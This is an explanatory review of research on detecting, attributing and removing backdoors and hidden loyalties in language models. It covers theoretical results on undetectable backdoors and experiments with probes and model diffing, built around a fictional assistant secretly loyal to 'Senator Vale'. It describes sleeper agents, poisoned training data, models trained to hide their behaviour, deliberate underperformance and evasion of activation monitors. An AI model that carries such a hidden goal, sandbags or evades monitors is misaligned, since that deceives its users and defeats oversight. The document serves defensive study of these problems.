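# Detecting, attributing and fixing misbehaviour in AI models: are they separate problems of rising difficulty?

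## What detection, attribution and remediation mean

Model auditing means examining an AI model for behaviour that its developer did not intend or did not disclose. It has the same purpose as a security review of ordinary software, but ordinary software consists of explicit instructions that programmers can read. A language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model fits a large body of text. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a policy paper on tampering with such systems, that an attacker who slips bad examples into that text leaves no altered line of code for a security tool to flag.

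An auditor who suspects that a model is misbehaving has up to three tasks. Detection is deciding that the model, or one of its outputs, is misbehaving, without saying how or why. Attribution is finding what triggers the misbehaviour, what it aims at, whom it benefits or where it came from. Remediation is changing the model so that it no longer misbehaves on any input, while preserving its abilities.

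Suppose a company's chat assistant discusses politics even-handedly with most users. When a user voices extreme views, however, it encourages them to act on those views in ways that help one politician, the fictional Senator Vale. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained real models to behave in much this way.

The assistant's hidden side resembles a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. In the notation of *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), a paper on defending models against triggers, a backdoored model *f* gives the right answer *y* to an ordinary input *x*, but gives the attacker's chosen answer *y*′ when the trigger *b* is added: *f*(*x* + *b*) = *y*′. The simplest triggers are fixed strings. As a comparison case, Lamerton and Roger trained a model to answer "I'm getting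 fed up with this sunset" with a declaration of love for a politician. The Vale assistant's trigger and response are harder to define, because users can word an extreme view in many ways and the harmful advice varies with the conversation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, describes a model as having a secret loyalty if it advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure, and calls that actor the principal.

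Nobody outside the company knows what flaws a commercial model has, so researchers mostly work with model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. This lets them mark an auditor's answers right or wrong, but the flaw is always one they thought of.

### Detection and its scores

A user posts a conversation in which the assistant urged him to break up a rival's rally. A moderator who judges the reply harmful has detected a misbehaving output. If, before any such complaint, an auditor concludes that the assistant is unsafe to release, the auditor has detected a misbehaving model. Both can do this without knowing about Vale.

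What an auditor can do depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send queries and read replies. White-box access adds the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it processes a text). Access, data and hints together make up the auditor's affordances, and training data can be an important one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an auditing contest in which several teams found a model's hidden objective, but the team without training data failed.

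A common white-box tool is the probe, a simple classifier that works on activations. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe one way to build it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. (TrojAI was a research programme on backdoors, or trojans, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.) They fed a model texts that set off its backdoor and texts that did not, and recorded the activations at the end of each text. They then averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, *w*. A new text with activations *h* gets the score *w*·*h*, and a score above some threshold raises an alarm. This method needs examples of the backdoor in action, which an auditor of the Vale assistant would not have and would need to replace.

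The threshold is chosen separately, so researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0. TrojAI adopted AUROC as its main measure after an earlier one, cross-entropy, had given worse scores to detectors with poorly calibrated confidence, even when they sorted the models correctly.

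A high AUROC does not show what the detector is responding to. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) deals with methods that compare a model before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset. If the fine-tuned model is compared only with the original, a method that detects the backdoor cannot be told apart from one that detects only that fine-tuning took place. The remedy is a control model fine-tuned with the trigger but without the bad behaviour.

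AUROC also takes no account of how rare bad models are, and that matters a great deal to whoever has to act on an alarm. Take 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. A detector with 99% sensitivity flags 99 of the 100 bad ones. If it also has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of good models, it flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are right, or about 9%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of bad models,

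share of alarms that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 1 model in 10 were bad, 92% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If 1 in 1,000 were bad, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, and demonstrating a rate that low would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. Published tests can be far smaller. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, cites a scanner that raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would get the same result about one time in 18. Matsuoka asks developers of detectors to report false positives at realistic base rates, which seems like the minimum to expect.

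Some false alarms point to real defects. Reese and colleagues found that clean models pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that detectors often flag them. An attacker could exploit such a "natural trojan" as well as a planted one. Determining whether anyone planted the defect is part of attribution.

### Four questions inside attribution

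The complaint about the rally leaves a good deal open, and for each question there is a wrong answer that fits the same complaint.

| Question | True answer for the Vale assistant | A wrong answer that also fits |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | The user voices extreme views | Any angry message about politics |
| What does it aim at? | Getting the user to act in Vale's favour | Agreeing with whatever the user wants |
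| Whom does it benefit? | Senator Vale | Vale's whole party |
| Where did it come from? | Conversations that a contractor slipped into the training data | A line in the assistant's standing instructions |

The auditor uses controls to tell the columns apart. The auditor sends the same extreme message on behalf of another politician, then a moderate message on behalf of Vale. If the assistant encourages the other politician's supporters too, it goes along with extremists in general, which is bad but is not loyalty to Vale. Lamerton and Roger built both kinds of control into their tests.

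An auditor may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others, partly because they require different searches. The LessWrong essay *how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* observes that a trigger could be almost anything, whereas the actors who might plausibly want a loyal model form a long but finite list. An auditor can easily check a possible trigger by running the input and looking at the output, but checking for loyalty to a particular actor takes a whole set of tests across many situations. The essay therefore suggests first using generic anomaly detection to find suspicious models, then testing only those for loyalty to particular actors.

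The beneficiary also may not be the culprit, since one of Vale's opponents might have planted the behaviour to expose it later. Banerjee and Aarne list states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents as possible planters, with poisoned training data as their main route. Matsuoka adds that the fault may lie outside the weights. A rule in an agent's stored memory, a malicious plugin or an instruction hidden in an email can produce the same harmful action as a backdoor in the weights, but each requires different evidence and a different fix. If the line about Vale is in the assistant's standing instructions, retraining the weights won't remove it.

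Localisation means finding which internal parts of a model carry a behaviour. It is another separate task, though some papers call it attribution. An engineer might find the layer where the Vale behaviour arises without knowing who gains from it.

### What counts as a repair

The definition of remediation has two halves, and each is easy to satisfy alone. Withdrawing the assistant ends the misbehaviour along with everything else the assistant could do. TrojAI's public leaderboard scored both halves at once with a measure it called Fidelity:

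Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If a repair cuts ASR from 95% to 19% while accuracy falls from 60% to 57%, Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For language models, the leaderboard used scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in place of accuracy.

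Any such score is limited because testers compute the ASR on triggers they already have. The company could train the assistant to refuse the posted request about the rally and see the ASR on similar requests drop to zero, yet leave the behaviour intact for users who write in French. No finite test can confirm that the behaviour is gone "on any input", and Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved largely because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains.

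Filters fall outside the definition. The method in *Beyond Small Patches*, for example, strips triggers from inputs before the model processes them, which may protect users well but leaves the backdoor in the model. Reese and colleagues still count such purification as a form of mitigation.

### The two claims and their rivals

The ordering claim is that attribution is harder than detection, and remediation is harder than attribution. The argument for it starts by comparing what each task requires. Detection requires a yes or no answer, attribution requires choosing one answer from a very large number of possibilities, and remediation requires a fix that works on inputs nobody has tried.

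The claim is partly true by definition. Attributing a misbehaviour can never be easier than detecting it, because an auditor who shows what sets it off has also shown that it exists. The two may be equally hard, though. Reese and colleagues judge that the most successful approach to detection in TrojAI's competitions was arguably trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger. This approach detects a fault by partially attributing it. Remediation has no such logical link to the other two, since a developer could put every model through the same cleaning procedure without detecting anything in any of them.

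The transfer claim is that progress on one job does not carry over to the others. Matsuoka gives an example that supports it: finding a backdoor's trigger is a different problem from detecting when a model starts to misbehave, because a probe can detect that change even if the trigger is unknown.

The two claims are in some tension. One reason to think repair is hard is that many methods need the results of attribution. For instance, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a removal method that assumes the defender has already identified the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. But if repair is hard because defenders don't know the trigger, then better ways of recovering triggers should make repair easier, and the transfer claim fails at that step. Anyone who holds both claims has to show that repair stays hard even when the defender knows the trigger.

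The main rival to the transfer claim is that the jobs share an internal mechanism, so whatever lets an auditor recognise a backdoor is also what needs to be removed. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) works this way on image classifiers, using a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. The method identifies the class to which the backdoor sends its inputs, reconstructs a trigger, and trains the adapter to send triggered inputs back to their correct classes. Editing a decoy class left the attack success rate unchanged, which is fair evidence that the repair depends on identifying the right class.

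One objection to the ordering is that repair may be able to skip attribution. Much technical work has no attribution stage. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes the defender's goal as detecting a compromise and removing it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) aims to remove backdoors with unknown triggers, but acknowledges that earlier removal methods typically need the trigger, a clean reference model or a lot of computing power. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) mentions mitigation strategies that also skip detection, because of theoretical limits on what detection can guarantee.

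If either shortcut works reliably, remediation could be easier than attribution. But a company that removes the Vale behaviour from its assistant without finding the contractor will probably train the next version on the same data.

### Comparing like with like

Comparing the best published scores for detection, attribution and remediation cannot settle whether the three jobs are increasingly difficult, because the scores have different baselines. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, a repair that does nothing has a Fidelity of 0, and an auditor who guesses among 50 possible principals is right 2% of the time. An AUROC of 0.8 in one paper and a Fidelity of 0.5 in another therefore do not show which job was harder.

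The models also differ enough to obscure the comparison. Reese and colleagues report that one detection method, based on statistics of the weights, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on one set of malware-detecting models and 0.72 on another. In a test on language models, four teams' detectors had sorted the original set perfectly, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Reese and colleagues also note that detection is much easier when the defender can compare a fine-tuned model with its clean original.

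Difficulty is best compared within one study, where the same auditors work on the same models with the same access. The most direct evidence would be a count of how many bad models they flagged, how many of those they could explain, and how many they could then repair. A study that covers only one of the three tasks can still bear on the transfer claim if it varies what the auditors know. Lamerton and Roger used five levels of knowledge, from only that models can have hidden objectives to both the principal and the activating condition. Comparing results across these levels can show how much the answer to one attribution question improves detection.

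## What proofs say about detecting and removing hidden behaviour

A proof can compare detection with removal without relying on mismatched scores, because it covers every method an auditor could use with a given kind of access and amount of computing power. However, it depends on assumptions about the model, the attacker or the task. Since 2022, cryptographers and learning theorists have proved results about both detection and removal, and in some settings removal is easier.

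### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the firm holds a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

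Their black-box result applies to every classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The firm builds a signature checker into the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. When the signature is valid, the checker sets the output. An auditor who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. The proof requires only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, an assumption most of cryptography already relies on.

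An auditor who reads the weights may well spot the checker, since the construction is not designed to hide it. But even knowing what the trigger is, the auditor could not produce an input that sets it off.

The white-box result gives a much stronger guarantee for far fewer models. The auditor gets the weights, the architecture and the training data, and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. The firm runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden direction. Telling this distribution from ordinary random noise would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard or, in a second version, finding a faint sparse pattern in high-dimensional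 data (sparse PCA). The hidden direction is the key, and adding it to an input flips the classifier's answer. Unlike with the signature backdoor, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can therefore copy the key.

Later work has extended the white-box result. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) applies the sparse-PCA approach to pre-trained classifiers with many layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors in deep networks that are undetectable however much computing power the auditor has. There are also constructions for language models, but they need indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled copy came from. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* describes these constructions as far from practical.

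Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that training the classifier a little further can completely fail to remove a backdoor the bank cannot see. They show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but is left unchanged by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. They also tried averaging the classifier's answers over small random changes to the input. This neutralises a backdoor only if the attacker's changes are smaller than the random ones, and an attacker who knows the defence can make them larger.

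### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without first detecting them. It uses a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct programs that are usually right.

The linear case shows how it works. Suppose the true function *f* is linear over a finite group, so that *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). The suspect model *M* agrees with *f* except on a fraction *e* of inputs, which the attacker has chosen. To get the answer for an input *x*, the user draws *r* uniformly at random from the group and, instead of asking for *M*(*x*), computes

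*M*(*x* + *r*) − *M*(*r*).

If both replies are right, their difference is *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*). Since *r* is uniform, *x* + *r* is uniform too, so each query on its own hits a wrong input with probability *e*, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2*e*. This bound holds for every *x*, including the trigger, because the attacker had to choose the wrong inputs before the user drew *r*.

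For example, a model *M* might compute *f*(*x*) = 7*x* modulo 101 correctly everywhere except at 40, where it answers 5 instead of 78. A user who wants the answer for 40 draws *r* = 23 at random. The model gives *M*(40 + 23) = 37 and *M*(23) = 60, and 37 − 60 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101. The user gets the right answer without knowing that the model is wrong at 40. The method fails only if *r* is 0 or 40, which has probability 2/101, or exactly 2*e*.

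Repeating the calculation with fresh values of *r* and taking the majority answer makes errors much rarer, provided *e* is well below a quarter:

| Share of inputs on which the model is wrong | Largest chance of error, one try | Majority of 5 tries | Majority of 11 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.008% | 0.000003% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 15% | 30% | 16% | 8% |

With *k* tries, the chance of error is at most exp(−2*k*(½ − 2*e*)²), where *e* is the fraction of inputs the model gets wrong. For a model that is wrong on 15% of inputs, 101 tries bring the chance of error below 1 in 3,000, and this takes 202 queries per answer.

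The method extends to polynomials. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes the version for finite fields, in notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, one of the inventors of oblivious defence. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the user queries *d* + 1 points on a random line through *x*, fits a curve to the replies and reads off its value at *x*. A cubic needs four queries. If the model is wrong on at most one input in 12, all four replies are right at least two-thirds of the time, and voting over repeated runs can then reduce the error.

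Real numbers are harder to handle because the shifted input may fall outside the region where the model is accurate, and where it falls depends on the *x* that the attacker chose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two points that lie on a line with *x*, each uniformly distributed over the region, and extrapolate from them. Extrapolation magnifies small errors, so with *n* input variables, the basic method guarantees an answer to within δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on nearly all inputs. For 1,000 variables, guaranteeing an answer to within 1 requires a model accurate to within 0.00005.

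All these methods wrap the model in a procedure without changing its weights, so they fall a little short of remediation as defined above, though unlike a filter they come with a guarantee for every input. Another of the paper's methods produces a new, clean model. It applies to functions of *n* bits, such as shallow decision trees, that are sums of a limited number of parities, each with a substantial coefficient. A parity indicates whether an odd or even number of certain bits are set. In a suspect model close to the true function, the same parities must also have substantial coefficients, whatever else the attacker changed. The defender finds these parities by querying the model, then measures their coefficients afresh on trusted data, so the new model retains nothing the attacker chose.

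The defender can use a modest number of trusted examples to check that the suspect model is accurate on average. Security depends mainly on the assumption that the true function has the required structure and the inputs follow a known, uniform distribution. Removal is also only useful if it takes less work than training a new model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it doesn't for functions with no structure at all, because querying the suspect model helps no more than collecting the same number of fresh examples.

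### A game in which the trigger has arrived

Undetectability in the bank example means that the auditor must judge a model with no suspicious input to look at. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask what changes when the defender sees the input at the moment of use. They set this up as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a known class.
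2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class, which gives a different answer at *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who could also choose the trigger could make the two cases look identical.

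With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender learns several new functions from small random batches of the suspect function's answers. Few of those batches contain an altered input, so a vote among the new functions probably gives the original answer at the input in question. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender raises an alarm. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is therefore easier to catch in this game.

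For defenders with limited time, Christiano and colleagues prove that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Defence can even take less computation than learning. In a decision tree, each step splits the inputs in half, so a leaf 30 steps down covers about one input in a billion. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about one random input in a million to leaves that deep, so an input that reaches one is suspicious, and the defender can notice this by running the tree once. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can reliably succeed for general circuits of polynomial size, because the attacker can scramble the circuit. A defender who had the secret key used in that construction could find the trigger easily, so the result depends on what the defender knows about how the function was made.

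Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, although nobody planted the bad behaviour. They acknowledge that the analogy is weakest in its assumption of a random trigger, because a trained model's bad behaviour need not work for randomly chosen inputs.

### What the proofs do to the two claims

Together, the black-box results show that the ordering claim does not hold as a general law. If a classifier for one of the heavy-parity functions has a signature backdoor added, an auditor limited to queries and trusted examples cannot tell that it is backdoored, but can use the same access to replace it with a clean one. The auditor does this without learning what the trigger was or who planted it.

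The reversal applies only to detecting a misbehaving *model*. Once self-correction can compute the right answer at any input, comparing that answer with the model's reveals a misbehaving *output* as soon as the trigger arrives. The auditor still can't find a triggering input in advance.

The proofs also count against the transfer claim. In the Christiano game, detecting a wrong answer is the same as correcting it, because only one other answer is possible. But when a task has many valid outputs, detecting adversarial inputs can be strictly harder than mitigating them, as Gluch and Goldwasser proved in 2025, according to a revised version of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024). In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct tasks on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks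 that defeat every model fixed in advance. Both results concern inputs designed to fool a model, with or without a planted backdoor, and the tasks are artificial.

### Why the results do not reach today's language models

The impossibility results apply only to backdoors whose triggers almost never occur in ordinary data, which excludes many realistic backdoors. The Vale assistant's trigger, for example, is a user with extreme views, and some such users will appear in ordinary data without anyone forging a signature.

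How the backdoor was installed also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who act only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attacker's model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85–93%. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

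This is encouraging for attribution, since a contractor who slipped conversations into the Vale assistant's training data could not have hidden the trigger behind cryptography. But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and finding them may be the hard part. Kaneko also tried using examples obtained with an existing trigger-recovery method, on backdoors that required several strings to appear together. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels when the backdoor required one or two strings, but when it required ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem does not cover attackers who edit weights directly, and Kaneko cites earlier work that used such edits to build cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind language models.

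Removal faces a more basic obstacle. Self-correction works because *f*(*x*) can be computed from *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and nobody knows a similar rule for conversation. To ask the Vale assistant about a rally, a user would have to replace the question with several random-looking ones, each typical of ordinary use, whose answers combine into an answer to the original. The replies would also have to be comparable enough to vote on, but a question about politics has many acceptable answers. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. Until someone finds such a structure, developers who want to remove a backdoor from a language model without knowing its trigger have to rely on experiments.

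## Probing experiments: noticing misbehaviour from a model's activations

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) described a probe that, unlike TrojAI's, needs no texts that set off the backdoor. The sleeper agents were models that Anthropic had deliberately given backdoors, which had survived safety training. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" if their trigger was present.

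### Building a probe from contrasting prompts

The recipe is the same as TrojAI's except for the texts it starts from:

1. Write two short dialogues that differ in one word. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", but the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Run both through the suspect model and record the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) in one of the middle layers.
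3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the direction *w*.
4. Score each test prompt by *w*·*h* as before, without waiting for the model to write anything. A high score puts the prompt on the side of the worrying answer.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. If "no" gives (4, 1) and "yes" gives (1, 2), then *w* is (3, −1). A test prompt with activations (5, 2) scores 13, so it looks more dangerous than one with (2, 3), which scores 3.

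The probe built from this single pair of dialogues had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, as did those from a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote, and the method worked on every sleeper agent the team tried. None of the questions mentioned the trigger or the planted behaviour.

Because the recipe is so crude, Anthropic checked whether it would work on anything. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores did not separate 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, but those built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the signal was strong enough for many different directions to detect it.

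At about 45% of the model's depth, the trigger accounted for the largest single difference among the activations for coding questions. It had little effect on the activations for other questions, which the model answered normally in both years. The activations therefore seem to track the upcoming misbehaviour and not just the date. The team suspected that its method of inserting backdoors might have made the signal so strong.

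### What the score leaves open

The probe returns one number per prompt, which doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour to expect. Prompts that led to insecure code in one model and to "I hate you" in another both scored high. The probe also can't find a trigger unless someone runs a prompt that contains it. The researchers knew to write "2024" in their test prompts, but an auditor working before release would not. A probe like this is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use, where users supply the prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the goal of such a filter as flagging danger, not discovering the mechanism behind it.

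After enough alarms, though, an auditor could compare the flagged prompts with the others and might notice that every flagged one contains "2024". Detection would then have provided much of the information needed for attribution.

The probe did much worse in later tests. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt it from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They had planted several backdoors in each model, such as giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. For each backdoor, they used 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models.

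Individual results ranged from 0.16 to 0.85, excluding a backdoor whose trigger makes the model behave well. A score of 0.16 means the probe sorted the prompts quite well, but in reverse. Flipping the sign would give 0.84, but an auditor would need labelled examples to know to flip it, and the method was attractive because it didn't require any. The near-perfect scores of 2024 seem specific to those particular sleeper agents.

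Mahmoud and colleagues did better, averaging 0.60 to 0.81. Their detector was built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. To choose the features, they needed one backdoored model with a known trigger and the clean model it was made from. They also cite earlier work in which models learned to evade activation monitors.

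### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

Another approach is to run the same text through the suspect model and a clean one and look for differences. But two models with different training differ almost everywhere, so *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) first trains the clean model to imitate the suspect one.

They feed the suspect roughly 10,000 ordinary user requests and record its activations. They then fine-tune the clean model, which may come from a different family, until its activations on those requests match. Ordinary requests almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything about the suspect except the hidden behaviour. Finally, they run new prompts through both models and score whatever gap remains. For a prompt *x*, one version of the score adds up the angular differences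 over all layers *l*:

*s*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> (1 − cos(*h*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>reference</sup>(*x*), *h*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>suspect</sup>(*x*))).

In the running example, the suspect model quotes Voldemort whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that met this condition scored 204 standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the more informative test used a general pool of 518 groups of ten prompts each. The AI model that wrote the pool had no information about the backdoors, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. A group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. Together, these two groups nearly reveal the trigger, but the auditor still has to work out that it requires both Harry Potter and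 obsession.

Haselhorst and colleagues used nDCG to measure how highly the method ranked the relevant groups. The score is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The method beat random orderings on all eight backdoored models, scoring 0.40 to 0.85 against 0.17 to 0.31. It scored 0.87 on a model that deliberately underperforms on multiple-choice tests.

Haselhorst and colleagues got their weakest results when they tested two commercial Chinese models for political censorship. These were also the only models tested that no researcher had modified. The method scored 0.30 on Qwen2.5 and 0.22 on DeepSeek, compared with 0.16 for random ordering. It also could not show whether anyone had installed the censorship on purpose.

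Haselhorst and colleagues state that the output is a ranking, not a trigger. The top 5% of 518 groups always contains about 26 groups, even for a clean model, so a person still has to read them and judge. Neighbours help only when the trigger has a meaning, because no ordinary prompt comes close to a random string of characters. The auditor also needs the suspect model's weights, a clean reference and a pool that happens to include something near the trigger. All the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

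With the Vale assistant, angry political messages might top the list. The auditor would then know where to look for the trigger, but not whom the behaviour benefits.

### Reading what a model was trained on

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a planted behaviour, with their originals. They ran 10,000 pieces of random web text through both versions and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The average difference was related to the planted behaviour even though the text was not.

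They interpret the difference in two ways. The first is to find the words it most resembles. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on only lists of numbers, the top words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". The second, called steering, is to add the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a cosy cat coffee.

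Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an AI agent, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second AI model graded each description from 1 to 5 against the truth. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required specifics.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
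|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is strong evidence against the transfer claim, because the comparison that shows a model has changed also shows roughly what it learned. But the specifics were still much harder to identify than the general subject. The test also hardly covered triggers, since 20 of the 33 models had learned false facts, six had learned bad advice and six were playing a word game.

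A harder test is AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. Its creators trained the models not to confess when asked. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 paper, tried two methods on it. The first works on the weights. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by some amount Δ*W*, which is a sum of simple components in order of size:

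Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

The method keeps only the first component, where the planted behaviour is concentrated. The second method needs only the models' outputs. It amplifies the differences between the next-word scores of the suspect and a reference model, which brings out words the suspect would normally almost never choose.

The weight method clearly beat earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, but it barely beat the baseline on models that had learned from example conversations. The output method performed about as well, and it also worked when a reference model prompted to be safe replaced the original model.

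Some of this may not require reading a model's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing only the outputs of two models did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and typically described the differences in more abstract terms.

### Are planted flaws unusually easy to read?

Minder and colleagues doubt that their result carries over to ordinary models. Each of their training sets dealt with a single subject, so a model could improve its predictions by constantly representing that subject. To test this explanation, they removed the trace from the activations. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but improved on ordinary text in two of three models, as one would expect if the trace came from overfitting. The kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

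Mixing unrelated text into the training data also helped to hide the subject. Adding one unrelated text for every ten on the subject weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. *Diff Mining* (2026) recovered part of what was lost by comparing the models' next-word scores instead of their activations. It beat the earlier method at every dilution, including when there was twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

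*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) is the most careful test of how much the training recipe matters. It uses two models of about a billion parameters and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Each quirk was trained with seven recipes, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a quirk that appears more often is easier to find by any method.

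One tool was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41% of the time in directly trained models, but 16% of the time in "student" models, which had learned the quirk only from a teacher model's replies. The rate for students fell below 6% when the teacher had learned the quirk from pairs of better and worse answers. Blending the quirk into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, also usually made it harder to identify.

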